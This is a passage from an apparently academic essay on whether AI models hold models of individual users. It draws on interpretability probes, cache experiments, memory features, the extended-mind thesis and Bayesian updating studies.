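There is also evidence against a single record of everyone. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used a task in which objects move between boxes, and found that probes could not read the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the final token. The model may look up each box's contents only when the task requires it. This does not rule out a separate file on each person, because a file on Carla could be spread over the tokens that mention her.

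An experiment could decide between the two readings by following a tag through one text. In the text, Ana introduces Carla and then her colleague Dev, with a fact about each. She later mentions them in reverse order, gives Carla a nickname, writes several thousand words about other things, and then adds new facts about both.

| Change | If the tag marks a place in the text | If the tag works as a thin file |
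|---|---|---|
| Reordering: Dev comes up before Carla | Dev gets the tag that Carla had | Each keeps the original tag |
| Renaming: Carla becomes Caz | "Caz" gets a new tag | "Caz" gets Carla's tag |
| Long gap: thousands of words of filler | Carla's new facts get a tag for their new place | Her new facts get her original tag |

The researchers would then swap the two tags in a final question about Caz. If the tag works as a file on one person, the model should answer with Dev's facts, both old and new. If it switches only the most recent facts, each passage has its own tags and nothing joins them into a record of one person.

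Earlier experiments cover parts of this test. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the later people but kept the order of introduction, and the grid kept its shape. The tag therefore survives one kind of reordering, at least in their artificial texts. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a method that estimates tags from half of the names and tests them on the other half. This method can show that a tag does not depend on a particular name, but not that it follows someone whose name changes partway through.

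Keeping people apart looks harder over long gaps. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal also weakened. But their texts introduced each group only once. Ana may mention Carla every few messages, and each mention could renew the tag, so the experiment should also vary how often Ana mentions her.

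## Can a model that recomputes its state at every token keep a model of a person?

If each mention of Carla has to renew her tag, it may seem that a transformer never keeps anything about anyone. It forms new activations at every token, its weights do not change in use, and nothing about Ana remains in the network after the conversation closes. Meeting Ana, by contrast, leaves lasting changes in a friend's brain. The network is more like someone with no lasting memory who rereads all of Ana's letters before writing each word of a reply. The objection is that only the transcript lasts, and a transcript is a record of what Ana wrote, not a model of her. Qasim and colleagues' experiment seems to support this objection, since their networks produced exactly the same tokens after losing the cache and starting again from the text.

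The objection is right about a closed conversation. Unless software has kept the transcript or some notes, when Ana returns next week the network has no more information about her than about Bea. The dispute is about what happens while the conversation is open, or when Ana reopens it.

### Three things that could last

The vehicle is the particular state that carries a piece of information, such as the keys and values stored for the word "blunt". The content is the information itself, whichever state carries it. The disposition is the system's readiness to use the information when it is relevant. An assistant that would warn Ana against penicillin if she asked about antibiotics has this disposition even when no probe can find the allergy in its latest activations.

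None of the four views clearly requires the same internal state to last. On the descriptive view, a state at message forty is about Ana if its description still fits only her. On the causal view, each new state must be causally connected to Ana, and the transcript provides that connection, just as a new print from an old negative is still a photograph of her. A file theorist who thinks of a mental file as a single lasting container would also require that container to persist. The functional view requires only the relevant disposition. On the graded view, a state is a better model the longer it lasts, but one that lasted for a single message could still be a model of her, though a poor one.

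The short life of activations therefore does not show that the assistant has no model of Ana. But the assistant would lose any such model if the content faded or if it could no longer use that content.

### What the cache carries

At each token, the network reuses cached results from earlier tokens instead of recomputing everything. The cached entries could contain little more than a copy of Ana's words, or inferences from them.

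Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this with prompts containing a rule, such as one allowing an assistant to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After a model had processed the prompt, Li replaced the cached entries for the status with those for "shipped". Llama-3.1-8B still acted on the old status. Recomputing the entries for every token after the status fully corrected the decision. The model had apparently already worked out what to do and stored the conclusion at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks.

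In another test, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later entries carried over the whole reversal, so they held more than a copy of the status. But when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, replacing the entries for the status was enough to change the decision, because the model went back and read them. If models treat people in the same way, the conclusion that Ana wants blunt answers may be stored in the entry for the full stop after her request, and an assistant that answers without reasoning may make little use of the request itself.

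Later entries can also preserve a link whose source is no longer accessible. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three models histories in which a fact changed, such as who created a comic-book character, and asked what was true before the change. They hid the old record and either kept the later entries, which the models had computed while the record was visible, or recomputed them without it. Recomputing cut accuracy on the old facts from 82% to 45% in Qwen3-32B and from 80% to 60% in Llama-3.2-3B. It also raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the current facts from 84% to 96%, so outdated information preserved in the entries can interfere with answers about the present.

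The cached entries for a passage can also retain a person's name that appeared only earlier in the prompt. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing caches, processed prompts that gave a family name and then a separate passage without it, and kept only the cached entries for the passage. When asked for the name, the model reusing these entries produced it for 35 of 100 names. Adding a delimiter to the question stopped the leak, which suggests that the trace is fragile.

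Qasim and colleagues' networks could rebuild the cache because they still had the whole text, but software may not keep all of it. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) let five models keep cached entries for only the latest 512 tokens, then asked for a secret code that had just fallen outside that window. With four possible answers, Mistral 7B chose correctly 97% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 82%, but the smallest Qwen model scored 32%, close to chance. When the models recomputed their states from the last 512 tokens of text, they scored at chance as soon as the code was outside those tokens. So in some models, the cache can hold information that the remaining text does not.

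### Arriving at the same estimate again

Suppose the odds that Ana wants blunt answers start at 1 to 1, and she sends three messages that are each, independently, twice as likely from someone who does. The odds are then

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

One system could store the running odds and double them after each message. Another could store only the messages and redo the whole multiplication each time. Both always get the same odds, so it would be strange to say that only the first has an estimate of what Ana wants.

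People's moods and plans change, so a good estimate also has to allow for movement between hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with artificial processes that move between a few hidden states and produce a token at each step. An ideal observer's belief is a list of probabilities, *η*, one for each hidden state. After token *x*, it becomes

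*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾)

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing *x*. The possible beliefs form a geometric pattern, which for one process is an intricate fractal. After training small transformers to predict the tokens, Shai and colleagues recovered this pattern from the activations with a linear map. In another process, several different beliefs imply the same next token. Distances between the network's states there matched distances between beliefs (an *R*² of 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

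The formula passes a belief from one step to the next. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer's attention instead draws on the earlier tokens in parallel to carry out a constrained version of the same inference. The transformer is therefore like the system that multiplies everything again, and it still gets close to the right belief.

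Large models can do this with processes that are new to them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. In the last quarter of each sequence, probes recovered the ideal beliefs with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the activations at the last ten positions, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Part of that shift may come from the edit changing the next-token prediction directly, since each belief implies a prediction.

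Evidence from ordinary language is more limited. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, steered one model along one of eight directions while it wrote, changing direction about every 20 tokens, and trained a small transformer on the resulting text. A probe on the small transformer identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for such patterns in existing models reading natural text, and only one candidate had both predictive and causal support.

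Shai and colleagues suggest that the theory also applies to users. A model would have to infer from the conversation both who the user is and what state that user is in now. They did not test this, and they had in mind users who appear in the training data. For Ana, the network might infer only which type of writer she resembles, and a belief about a type fails on specificity even if the network recomputes it reliably.

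### Memory without constant firing

Human memory may not need a continuously active state either. Working memory holds information, such as a name someone has just heard at a party, for a few seconds. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* describes evidence that neurons can fire intermittently or even not at all during that time, although neuroscientists long thought they had to keep firing throughout. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* proposes that temporary changes in the connections between neurons retain the memory, and a later cue makes it active again. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* reports such a gap in recordings from macaques. Prefrontal activity stopped carrying information about the previous trial when a new stimulus appeared, then carried it again shortly afterwards.

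Silent storage, in which the brain holds a memory without persistent firing, is disputed. Some of the evidence for it came from experiments in which a remembered item seemed to vanish from people's EEG, then reappeared after they were shown a neutral image. *Pinging the brain with visual impulses* argues that these memories were electrically active all along. *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance* reports that errors are more likely on trials with weaker persistent firing. Both sides may be partly right, since the simulated monkey cortex in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* stored items by persistent firing at medium dopamine levels and silently at low or high ones.

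Silent storage, if it is real, would show that a memory can survive gaps in activity. That resolves only part of the objection, because the memory is still held in changed connections between neurons. A transformer's weights do not change from token to token, so the nearest equivalent is the cache, or the transcript from which the network can rebuild it.

Language models show something like the split between dormant and active memory. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. Probes could identify the task throughout the prompt, but a state that could be copied into another run to make the model perform the task formed only at certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. An assistant might similarly carry a faint trace of Ana's wish for bluntness all along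 but form a usable state only when it starts to reply.

### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network has a state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

new state = *f*(old state, new token)

State-space networks such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state. Each token overwrites that state, so what holds the model of Ana does not last unchanged here either, though these networks may seem better able to keep one. The network also has to fit Ana's plans into the same space as everything else, and unlike a transformer with a full cache, it cannot go back to her words for anything it has dropped. Shai and colleagues expected to find the same belief patterns in Mamba, and they cite later work that found them in recurrent networks.

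A transformer that keeps only recent entries is closer to a recurrent network, but it has a limit that recurrent networks lack. Information can move forward by at most *W* − 1 tokens per layer, where *W* is the number of tokens kept, so DeLise and Cromelin put the furthest it can travel through *L* layers at

*L*(*W* − 1) tokens

With 32 layers and a 512-token attention window, information can reach the current token from at most 16,352 tokens back. Anything Ana said before that can influence the reply only if she or the assistant has since repeated it or written something that reflects it.

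Even a system with an explicit user state, such as the one Luo and colleagues built, may infer that state at every turn from the dialogue history and the latest message.

### From turn 2 to turn 40

Researchers know little about how well a network's information about its user lasts over a long conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tracked gender, race and class over only five or more turns, and Holmov and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) followed 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and found that a direction for the user's role weakened as the conversations went on. But the model was playing the user, so the direction represented the model's own role rather than another person.

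A probe trained early in a conversation may also stop measuring the same thing later on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. During a conversation in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god, the probe's readings reversed for questions on that topic but stayed roughly the same for basic science. Replaying a script that another model had written was enough to cause the reversal. If Ana and the assistant talk at length about her plans, a probe for her plans could become inaccurate while one for her age still works.

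A test could start with many pairs of conversations like Ana's and Bea's. In the second turn, Ana asks for bluntness and Bea for reassurance. Everything else is identical, including scripted replies from the assistant, so any difference at turn 40 must come from turn 2. The researchers train a probe to tell the two wishes apart at turn 2, then make these checks at turn 40:

| Check at turn 40 | If Ana's and Bea's results still differ correctly | If they do not |
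|---|---|---|
| Read the probe from turn 2 | The content has lasted in a similar form. | The content has faded or changed form. |
| Train a new probe | The content has lasted, perhaps in a new form. | No probe of this kind can find it at that token. |
| Ask for advice | The disposition has lasted. | The assistant no longer uses the wish for this advice. |
| Delete the cached entries for the request, then ask for advice | Later entries carry the wish. | The assistant was relying on the request itself. |
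| Replay the whole transcript with a new cache | The transcript is enough to restore the state. | The original state depended on something outside the transcript. |

If both probes fail but the advice is still right, the assistant probably looks up Ana's wish only when it needs it. That would be evidence against a continuously present state, but on the functional view the assistant could still have a model of her. To check that a failure after deletion comes from losing the request, the researchers should also delete passages of the same length elsewhere.

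In a real conversation, the assistant's replies would differ too, and a line such as "I'll be direct" could still reveal Ana's wish after the deletion. To check for this, the researchers could rebuild the later entries with her request hidden. If the advice still suits her, the remaining text is enough to reveal what she wants. If the advice suited her before the rebuild but not after, the old entries contained information about her wish.

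The deletion is harder in networks that mix attention with a recurrent state. Zhou and colleagues could hide a record from the attention layers of one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, but its recurrent states had already absorbed the record and did not store it as a separate entry that a researcher could remove.

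## Do stored memories count as part of the model of the user?

When Ana comes back next week, any information the assistant has about her specifically will come from records that software stored outside the network. Suppose they include her preference for blunt answers. The assistant may already have a model of her before she types anything, or it may only have information it can use to build one.

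### What assistants keep, and when the network gets it

The simplest record is a list of facts. ChatGPT began keeping one in April 2024, mostly adding facts that users told it to remember, such as a trip to Singapore in July. Facts like this go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the list's successor, a background process that reads past chats, writes a summary of the user and revises it over time, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. Claude keeps short files on separate topics and adds to them during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can read and edit these files.

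Assistants can also use material that was not written as a record of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. Google lets Gemini use a person's email, photos, searches and YouTube history.

Some stored memories reach the network at the start of every conversation. Claude Code keeps an index of notes about the user and the project, and Anthropic states that it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The index points to longer files, which Claude opens only when it needs them. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this is likely to improve a reply. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can also search a user's past chats, and that each search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

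Such searches use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, used it to build Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions as the philosopher Andy Clark. They cut 58 of Clark's publications into 7,931 paragraphs, and a separate network turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into a similar list, *q*, and measures how far it is from each paragraph's list, *c*:

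distance = (*q*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *c*₂)² + … + (*q*₁₅₃₆ − *c*₁₅₃₆)²

It then pastes the 20 nearest paragraphs into the prompt along with the question. If an assistant searches Ana's chats this way when she asks about night shifts, it may miss the chat where she asked for blunt answers, because that chat was about something else.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a record outside someone's head can be part of what that person believes. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened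 the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead, even with exactly the same brain.

Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one. To check these against a real product, suppose Ana uses Claude Code to write a program for her ward's shift rota, and Claude saves a note that she is a nurse who wants blunt answers.

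Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it could be relevant. A line in Claude's index meets this condition because it is in the context of every session. A longer file may not, since Claude can answer without opening it. Clark and Chalmers say that the more often people act without checking their diary, the less clearly its contents count as their beliefs. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to save anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats.

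Otto can also access the information without difficulty. Claude has even easier access to the index line, which is already in its context. Opening a longer file takes one more step, and finding a past chat requires a search that may fail.

Otto automatically accepts what he reads in the notebook. A model can accept that Ana wants bluntness and still fail to be blunt, so Anthropic's warning that Claude may not follow the instructions in its memory files doesn't show that Claude fails to accept them. If anything, models rely on notes too readily, since in the *PairPref* tests they applied stored preferences where they didn't belong. Requiring automatic acceptance may also be too strict. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts them. The names still seem to be part of his memory. Likewise, an assistant that asks Ana whether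 she still wants bluntness has not lost its information about her.

Finally, each entry is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it at some point. It is unclear whether a network does anything consciously. If judging a fact worth saving is enough, the notes Claude wrote meet this condition, but an instruction file that a colleague wrote and memories that Ana imports from another company's assistant do not. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this condition, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

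By these standards, the line in Claude's index is close to an entry in Otto's notebook, but an old chat that only a lucky search would find is not.

### Causing a state or being part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a thing can be closely and reliably linked to a thinker without being part of the thinker's mind. The neurons that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. Similarly, the note about bluntness helps cause the network's state about Ana, but so does her keyboard, and nobody would call the keyboard part of a model of her.

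This is a good reason not to count everything that affects the network. But besides the link between Otto and his notebook, Clark and Chalmers rely on the claim that the notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, which a keyboard does not.

Adams and Aizawa also require cognitive processes to involve content that does not derive from social convention. The word "nurse" in a file means what it does because English speakers use it that way, so the file would fail this test. The test matters less for whether the file is part of a model than for whether it thinks. A map is a model of a city even though its symbols are also conventional.

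The remaining dispute is about what counts as part of the system. An individual model is an internal state, and the note is outside the network but inside the product that Ana uses. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, points out that many commercial systems combine a language model with access to outside software. When people ask whether "the assistant" has a model of them, they usually mean the whole product, in which case the store is internal.

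Clark has not drawn this conclusion for every such system. Smart and colleagues asked whether Digital Andy counts as an extended AI system and decided that it does not, even though Digital Andy depends on its database to answer as Clark would. One difference from Otto is that separate software runs every search for Digital Andy, whereas Otto decides when to look something up. Claude can decide to search old chats or open a file, so in this respect it is more like Otto than Digital Andy is.

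In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that human minds naturally build outside resources into their thinking. On that view, the notes might be part of Ana's own mind. If she relies on the assistant to keep track of her application deadlines, the notes do for her what the notebook does for Otto.

### A store or tuned weights

The closest counterpart to Inga would be a network with weights tuned to Ana. Smart and colleagues contrast Digital Andy with DigiDan, an earlier project in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. DigiDan's knowledge of Dennett is in its weights, while Digital Andy gets Clark's words from a database and its weights stay the same.

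If a tuned network and a network with notes gave Ana the same advice on every question, it would be strange to say that only the tuned one had a model of her. They would still differ in practice, because a search of the notes can miss something, while the tuned network doesn't need to search. Notes are easier to edit, since Ana can delete a line from a file but can't find a matching line in the weights. They are also easier to move. Digital Andy's database works with newer GPT models without any changes, whereas tuned weights belong to one network.

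### Unread, altered and shared notes

In the Transluce study by Zhong and colleagues, Claude's index named the user and linked to a longer file on the user's identity. Claude's behaviour shifted even though it never opened that file. The file cannot have caused the shift, but it could still have been part of a model of the user, just as Inga has beliefs she isn't using. As with the penicillin allergy that no reply had yet used, this depends on whether Claude would have opened the file to answer a question that required it.

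**A note can also reach the network without affecting its replies.** For example, the assistant might load the line about bluntness and then write Ana three paragraphs of comfort. Researchers could test whether the line ever matters by deleting it and comparing the replies to many questions. In ChatGPT, users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. If Ana does this for her application abroad, the assistant may still need the information to avoid mentioning it.

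Users can correct notes, and in Claude one correction applies to every later conversation. If Ana changes "nurse" to "ward manager", the information still comes from her. A change by a stranger is harder to classify. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with. He would if belief does not require that he accepted the entry in the past. On the functional view, the stranger's line is part of a bad model of Ana, because the assistant uses it to advise her. On the causal view, the line comes from the stranger, but by Evans's rule the file as a whole remains about Ana as long as she is its dominant source.

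A network may not be able to identify who wrote the text it receives. Teams often share Claude Code's instruction files, and the software delivers the files' contents as a user message, just as it delivers Ana's own requests.

Two networks can read the same store, since Anthropic lets users move memories between Claude and other companies' assistants. If the store is the model of Ana, the networks share one model, but if the activations are the model, there are two. The networks might also interpret a line such as "wants blunt answers" differently, with one leaving out the pleasantries and the other criticising her plans. In that case it seems better to say that they share a record of Ana but have different models of her.

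**A shared account can instead mix two people into one set of notes.** If Ana and Bea both use it, the notes may describe a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds who wants both blunt answers and reassurance. ChatGPT and Claude can show which past chat some details came from, but not who was typing. Google partly solves this for photos by having users select which group of faces is theirs before Gemini can use Google Photos to personalize replies. Ana and Bea would have to say who is writing, or use separate projects, for which Claude keeps separate memories.

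### Measured effects of stored notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a user's favourite sports in the system prompt, as if a memory feature had carried them over from earlier chats, and asked models to recommend either a stereotypically male occupation or a stereotypically female one. GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped occupation in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% when they were associated with women (±5.3 points each). But when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

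A stored profile can therefore have a large effect. But this profile is no more specific to one person than a guess at the user's gender based on the topic, because Bea's notes would change the advice in the same way if she liked the same sport.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and reports that its 2026 system improved on all three. These tests score the replies, and they would need to compare matched users to show that the memories are specific to one person. Researchers could swap Ana's and Bea's notes, as the prediction test does with activations, and check whether the advice suits Ana less well. Repeating the test with a second network would show how much the benefit of having the right notes depends on the network that reads them.

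### Store, activations or both

On the descriptive view, the individual model is whatever contains a description that only Ana fits. The stored notes are more likely to contain one than the activations in a single conversation, because a year of notes could single her out, while the activations reflect only the notes that the software loaded and what she has typed since. If several people share an account, the mixed notes may fit none of them, and on this view they would not be a model of anyone.

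The causal view can count the store and the activations separately. The store holds information from Ana and groups it under her account, much like a mental file. The software developer Simon Willison found that an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory left out the model's own replies, so it was more purely a record of the user. The activations that form when the network reads the notes also carry information from Ana, through the store.

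The functional view favours counting the stored notes, together with the network's readiness to find and use them, as the model of Ana. Notes that no network reads cannot guide a reply, and without the notes a new conversation begins with nothing that distinguishes Ana from Bea. On this view, the activations would be the form the stored information takes while in use.

On the graded view, the store lets the model persist, and the activations let it affect what the assistant does. Either can be specific to Ana. If she deletes her notes after a conversation has loaded them, the assistant still has a model of her, but only until that conversation ends.

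## Does the state change as it should when new evidence about the person arrives?

An assistant's information about Ana will mislead the assistant unless it changes as she reveals more, whether it is held in a store or in activations. To meet the updating criterion, it must change in the right direction and by the right amount, both of which probability theory defines.

Suppose Ana wants help booking flights to job interviews abroad. At first the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 that she puts price before everything else. She then picks the cheapest flight. If people who put price first do this 80% of the time and other people do it 30% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

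(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If she picks the cheapest flight again, the same calculation raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. An assistant that stayed at 0.5 would be ignoring her choices, and one that jumped to 0.99 after the first choice would be giving too much weight to weak evidence.

Researchers usually don't know what probabilities a network starts from, but they can still test for patterns that the rule implies:

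| Test | Example | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ana picks the cheapest flight once and a dearer one once. | The probability ends at 0.43, whichever came first. |
| Noise | There is an even chance that she made her first choice by tossing a coin. | The probability rises only to 0.62, not to 0.73. |
| Related beliefs | 90% of people who put price first would accept a stopover, and 40% of others would. | After her first choice, the probability that she would accept one rises from 0.65 to 0.76. |
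| Other people | The assistant also has an estimate for Bea. | Bea's estimate stays where it was. |

The test of related beliefs applies the coherence standard for beliefs to a change over time. The last test needs a qualification, because Ana's choice is also weak evidence about Bea if the assistant is unsure how thrifty nurses are in general. The estimate of Bea's thrift should still move much less than the estimate of Ana's. If the two always move together, the state is about nurses in general rather than Ana.

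A system can pass some of these tests without ever updating its estimate. If an assistant ignores every choice Ana makes, the order of those choices won't affect its estimate, so researchers must first show that her choices change the estimate.

### Training a model to learn from choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a flight-booking task to compare language models with an ideal calculation. They simulated 624 users, each with a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for departure time, duration, stops and price. A user gives every flight the score

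*w₁* × departure time + *w₂* × duration + *w₃* × stops + *w₄* × price

and picks the flight with the highest score. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights.

They also wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, and after each choice it rules out those who would have chosen differently. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the right flight. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

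| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the ideal program's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Most untrained models improved little after the first round, and Gemma did no better with 30 rounds. But a model can also recommend poorly because it fails to use its estimate of the user. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and let the program choose flights from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. When they instead gave Gemma the program's own estimate of the preferences, its recommendations hardly improved. Gemma therefore had trouble both acquiring information about the user and using it.

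Training on the ideal program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though the program often guesses wrong in early rounds. This is probably because the right answer may depend on preferences the user has not yet revealed, while the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Training on the guesses also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. For example, a choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's price preference than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The skill carried over to hotels, where accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, and to online shopping, where it rose from 54% to 73%.

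Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well with them from the beginning but did not improve over the rounds. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a guess about travellers in general is often right. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this shortcut as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant that used it would be right about Ana if she is thrifty, without having learned anything from her, but would keep getting Bea wrong if she pays extra for direct flights. In the simulations, Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions. Improvement over time, especially for unusual people, is therefore better evidence of updating than accuracy is.

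### Looking for the revised belief inside the network

A model trained to copy the ideal program's recommendations might do so without estimating anyone's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal states of three versions of Gemma: one untrained, one trained on right answers, and one trained on the program's guesses. They set four requirements: the model must act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the right beliefs about the user, causally use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly.

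In the fifth round, the guess-trained model agreed with the ideal program 84% of the time, the answer-trained model agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained model was near chance. Shuffling the first four rounds or making one of the user's choices random made no significant difference to either trained model, but making three choices random significantly reduced agreement. When the guess-trained model disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The answer-trained model's mistakes followed the program's ranking less closely, with 48% on the second choice and 26% on the last.

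The researchers trained probes to read a probability for each possible weight on each feature. In both trained models, these probabilities became readable from around layers 15 to 25 of 42. At the best layer, the probabilities read before the fifth choice diverged from the ideal program's by 0.25 in the guess-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained model, where 0 is a perfect match. Treating every weight as equally likely gives a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and the untrained model did about as badly.

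They also subtracted the activation at the user's feedback in round three from the one in round four, and trained a probe to predict from this difference how the ideal program's beliefs had changed. The correlation was 0.59 for the guess-trained model and 0.53 for the answer-trained one. The activations therefore contain information about the latest change in belief as well as the resulting belief.

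However, the model's probabilities over the three flights were no closer to the ideal program's in conversations where its beliefs were decoded better. Beliefs might still matter, because a model with accurate beliefs can fail to clearly favor either of two flights that suit the user almost equally well. But the probes alone could not show whether the model used the information they decoded.

**Using.** To test this, the researchers averaged activations from 500 conversations in which the ideal program was most confident of a preference, such as a liking for long flights. They mixed this average, *v*, into the activations of other conversations:

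new activation = 0.5*h* + 0.5*v*

The next test measured whether the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. The guess-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52, while a random vector had almost no effect. The patch had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens, and patching one token at one layer did nothing, so the belief seems to be spread across layers and tokens. Patching the upper layers also failed, although probes could still decode the belief there.

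Patching beliefs between the two models showed that the answer-trained model had worse beliefs and also made less use of them. Beliefs from the guess-trained model raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, but the guess-trained model scored 0.77 with the same beliefs. Patching in the other direction lowered the guess-trained model's score to 0.61.

The researchers also fed each model's decoded beliefs into the ideal program's rule for choosing flights. This raised agreement with the ideal program by 0.02 for the guess-trained model, to 0.86, and by 0.09 for the answer-trained model, to 0.78. The guess-trained model was already using its beliefs about as well as it could, while the answer-trained model held information about the user that it did not fully use.

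Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the guess-trained model fully meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two. The evidence for causal use is weaker in other networks, because the same patching had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B.

They also asked whether the model revises a running estimate or recomputes it from all the choices. To test this, they blocked attention so that only one route was possible at a time. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only pass an estimate from round to round, and to 0.68 when it could only gather all the earlier choices at once. Recomputing seems closer to what the model does, though neither route is enough by itself. In the box task of *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, CodeLlama 13B also seemed to gather information about a box's contents only when asked about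 them. Models may therefore update by forming a new state instead of editing an old one.

These experiments leave two rows of the first table untested. Each simulated user's preferences were unrelated to one another, so learning that someone likes cheap flights implied nothing about whether they mind stopovers. Each conversation also had only one user, so the results can't show whether evidence about Ana would wrongly change an estimate of Bea.

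### Evidence that arrives in a conversation

Models without special training already update partly as they should. In a courtroom-style task, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models responded to the strength of the evidence and partly ignored its order, but departed from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it. The review *Everything Is Prediction* reports that the order of examples in a prompt affects models' predictions.

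Longer conversations can make matters worse. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had models play Twenty Questions and infer people's taste in films. They found that even GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. Both problems grew with the length of the history. Their remedy was to have the model check each possibility against every earlier answer and discard those that didn't fit. (Consistency with Bayes' rule also declines over repeated games, according to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026).)

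*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven untrained open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence arrived one turn at a time. When predicting a biased coin, small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Larger models can therefore respond more to evidence and still update by the wrong amount.

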